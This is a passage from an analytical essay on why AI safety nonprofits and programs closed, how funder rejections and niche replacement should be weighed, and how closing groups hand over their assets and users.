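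Training for Good planned a test of this kind to decide whether to expand, keep or end a program. The organizers would compare the program's value with its running costs and with what the staff and fellows could have done instead. But they had already dropped six programs by then, so the test could only apply to the ones they kept. Good Ventures continued to back their choice and lists $461,069 in January 2025 for two more cohorts of the policy fellowship and for general costs.

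It also matters who makes the judgement. *Practical Considerations for Nonprofit Closure*, a guide for charities, treats dissolution as a decision for the board, but boards hardly appear in the AI safety groups' own accounts. Commenters on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post about whether people in effective altruism quit too early, disagreed about who should decide. A consultant who had worked with more than 50 teams outside effective altruism wanted boards to decide, with more distance from the founders. The consultant had recommended closure about a dozen times and could remember only one organization or program that took the advice seriously. Another commenter trusted the people running a project to decide, since closing it usually goes against their interests. That is a good argument when founders would lose their jobs, but a weaker one for Atlas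 and the LTFF, where the people deciding had other work they preferred.

### When several rejections are really one opinion

Eight funders turned down the Center for AI Policy. These rejections are stronger evidence against it if the funders formed their opinions separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder rejects 90 percent of weak projects and 50 percent of good ones, and that an observer starts out thinking a project is equally likely to be weak or good. After one rejection, the probability that it is weak is:

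0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64 percent.

Each independent rejection multiplies the odds of "weak" over "good" by 1.8. Eight of them multiply the odds by 1.8⁸, or about 110, and raise the probability of "weak" to 99 percent. But if all eight funders asked the same adviser and followed the answer, the observer has learned only one opinion and should stay at 64 percent. If the eight rejections amount to two independent opinions, the probability is 76 percent.

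A general shortage of money also makes rejections weaker evidence of a project's quality. Suppose each funder has so little money that it rejects 80 percent of good projects and 90 percent of weak ones. Eight fully independent rejections would then raise the probability that a project is weak to only about 72 percent.

Both problems exist in AI safety. Some funders had heard about the Center for AI Policy from third parties, and two funders who follow the same evaluator on Lightcone Commons are likewise relying on a single assessment. Money also became scarcer after FTX failed.

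One adviser who knows a project well may judge it better than eight grantmakers who have each read the application in a hurry. But if all eight rely on that adviser, it is a mistake to treat their decisions as eight independent judgments. A founder could make this mistake less likely by asking each funder whether it assessed the work itself, whom it consulted, and whether it would have funded the project if it had had more money.

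### When another provider has filled the niche

A niche is filled when another provider currently serves the same users at comparable quality, not just when its website describes similar work. Successif's career mentoring for professionals who want higher-impact work sounds close to what Arkose did, but Arkose wrote to machine learning researchers who might never have looked for a mentor. Successif would fill Arkose's niche only if it reached those researchers too.

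In an invented example, a program helps 100 people a year. If it closed, another provider would serve 60 of them equally well, so the program's counterfactual value is helping 40 people a year. If its staff could help the equivalent of 50 people a year elsewhere, closing it would help the equivalent of 10 more people a year.

Now suppose the other provider won't open for two years. Closing today would lose 100 people a year and gain the equivalent of 50, a net loss of 100 over the two years. The organizers should keep the program running until the other provider is ready, then close it.

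The other provider's quality can also change the answer. If it is already open but helps its users only half as much, the 60 people who move keep half the benefit. The program's counterfactual value is then 100 − 30 = 70, so it should stay open. With these numbers, closing is worthwhile only if the other provider is at least 83 percent as good.

The estimate of what staff could do elsewhere needs the same scrutiny. In the comments on the post about project cancellations, someone from Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator that had seeded Training for Good, guessed that about 75 percent of founders who close one of its charities go on to something most people would regard as very high impact. The post's anonymous author replied that such jobs attract excellent applicants anyway. In the example, if the next-best applicant would have achieved 80 percent as much, the staff's move adds 10 instead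 of 50, and closing the program causes a net loss of 30 a year.

The same commenter thought charities close too rarely. They expected that, out of six charities founded together, closing the weakest two after two years and moving their staff and money to the strongest two would do far more good. That closure rate, about a third, would be roughly double the incubator's actual rate. The post's author worried instead that applauding people who quit may teach others to give up too soon, since projects with a small chance of a very large success often look like failures at first.

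Organizations are right to compare a program with the alternatives, but after two years their estimates of a training program's value may be little better than guesses. Of these cases, Atlas is the most likely to have closed too early, because its students were still years from starting careers. A desire for praise can hardly explain the decisions at RAISE, Arkose or the Center for AI Policy, which had run out of money or nearly had.

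A provider that fills a gap can also close later. FTX's regranting program had seemed to replace Training for Good's grantmaking course, but it ended when the exchange collapsed. Organizers should therefore also check how long another provider's funding will last before relying on it.

### What helps a program survive

Keeping a separate legal entity seems to protect money and commitments better than services. Atlas ended its summer programs but could still pay scholarships. AI Safety Support's career calls ended, though its charity kept hosting other projects. The Center for AI Policy still had a corporation after it stopped lobbying.

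A successor may not want the whole entity, because it would also take on any unknown liabilities. *Governance, Assets, and Permissions*, a set of notes on handing over projects, recommends transferring named assets and obligations instead, so that both sides know what has moved. It warns that transferring a domain name does not transfer the old group's commitments about data privacy. For example, a new group could use Arkose's reading list immediately, but would have to check whether it could use the records of people who had taken calls. The notes also advise against leaving a domain under one person's login, since everyone else can be locked out if that person leaves suddenly.

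Reusable materials help most when someone already knows how to use them. Nobody is known to have continued RAISE's lessons, but Training for Good's policy careers course survived because former trainees and interns were ready to run it.

The university grants, the AI Safety Fund and the LTFF had the clearest continuity, and all three had a named recipient. Covarrubias and Topaz at Kairos already knew many of the users and tasks from mentoring student organizers. Open Philanthropy's opinion of the groups had not changed, which also made it easier to present the change as a transfer instead of a loss of confidence.

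Choosing a recipient openly can be expensive. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the leaders of a closing nonprofit describe paying $50,000 to each of the seven finalists being considered to take over its work. That $350,000 total is more than twice what the Center for AI Policy had left in May 2025. A charity can also divide its work among several recipients. The Full Frame Initiative, which advised social service agencies, closed in June 2025 with $1.6 million in the bank and passed its work to 19 longtime collaborators, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025).

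Transfers like these need time and cash. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Leading at the End*, the consultant John MacIntosh recommends three to six months of operating funds for a good closure. At the Center for AI Policy's rate of spending, that would have been $400,000 to $800,000. RAISE never had more than two months of funds. Closing completely may take up to a year, and board members may have to finish the legal work after the staff have left. It is hard to know when to start, because a group about to run out of money for good can look much like one having a bad few months. Leaders often say afterward that they wish they had started sooner.

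*Preserving Your People*, from the same set of notes as the advice on assets, suggests giving users more notice the more they depend on a project, and helping them stay in touch through a forum or mailing list they control. By that standard, people with a daily desk at the Lightcone Offices needed their eight weeks' notice more than student groups needed notice from Open Philanthropy, since Kairos opened a replacement on the same day.

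These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. The three grant programs had a recipient, money and time for a transfer largely because funders still wanted the work to continue. Arkose and the Center for AI Policy had lost that support, and better paperwork would not have replaced it. The Lightcone Offices are a partial exception, since FAR Labs later provided much of the same service without a handover.

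### Limits of the evidence

Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. Each was included because someone announced or explained the decision. A volunteer group whose organizers found jobs and stopped answering email would probably be missing. Such groups may have closed for different reasons and left less behind.

*Map of AI Safety v2* describes a directory with a "graveyard" of discontinued organizations and projects, which may be a better sample. A researcher could contact the people who ran each project listed there, including projects that never published a farewell post. The graveyard would still omit closures its maintainers hadn't heard about, and some cases, such as AI Safety Support's indefinite pause, would be hard to classify. LessWrong also has a collection of post-mortems, which a commenter on Alfrink's post was compiling in 2019, but it includes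 only projects whose organizers wrote one.

There seems to be no published closure rate for AI safety groups. The incubator's figure of about one charity in six is a rough estimate from someone involved in running the incubator, and many of its charities work on global health. The general guides to closing a nonprofit are based on their authors' experience, not on tests of whether organizations that follow the advice do better. One participant in the discussion of cancellations hoped to write a research paper based on interviews with people who had closed projects.

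Interviews would also help because the existing accounts are mostly the organizers' own, and many date from the days around the announcement. *Preserving Your People* says that grief over a failed project can interfere with learning from it, and that a discussion a month after closing captures more than one in the final week. Alfrink's post-mortem was published later, about five months after RAISE stopped.

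The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates Meridian's closure announcement to June 2025, but Meridian published it on May 12.

The largest gaps in the table concern former staff and users. For most of the organizations that lost their staff, only the leader's next job is known, if anyone's is, so it is hard to estimate what the other staff achieved elsewhere. There is even less information about former users. Arkose surveyed participants six months after their calls, so a small team can follow up with users. A closing organization could send one more survey asking where people had since found the same help and how good it was. The answers would be more direct evidence of whether a niche had been filled than a list of similar providers.
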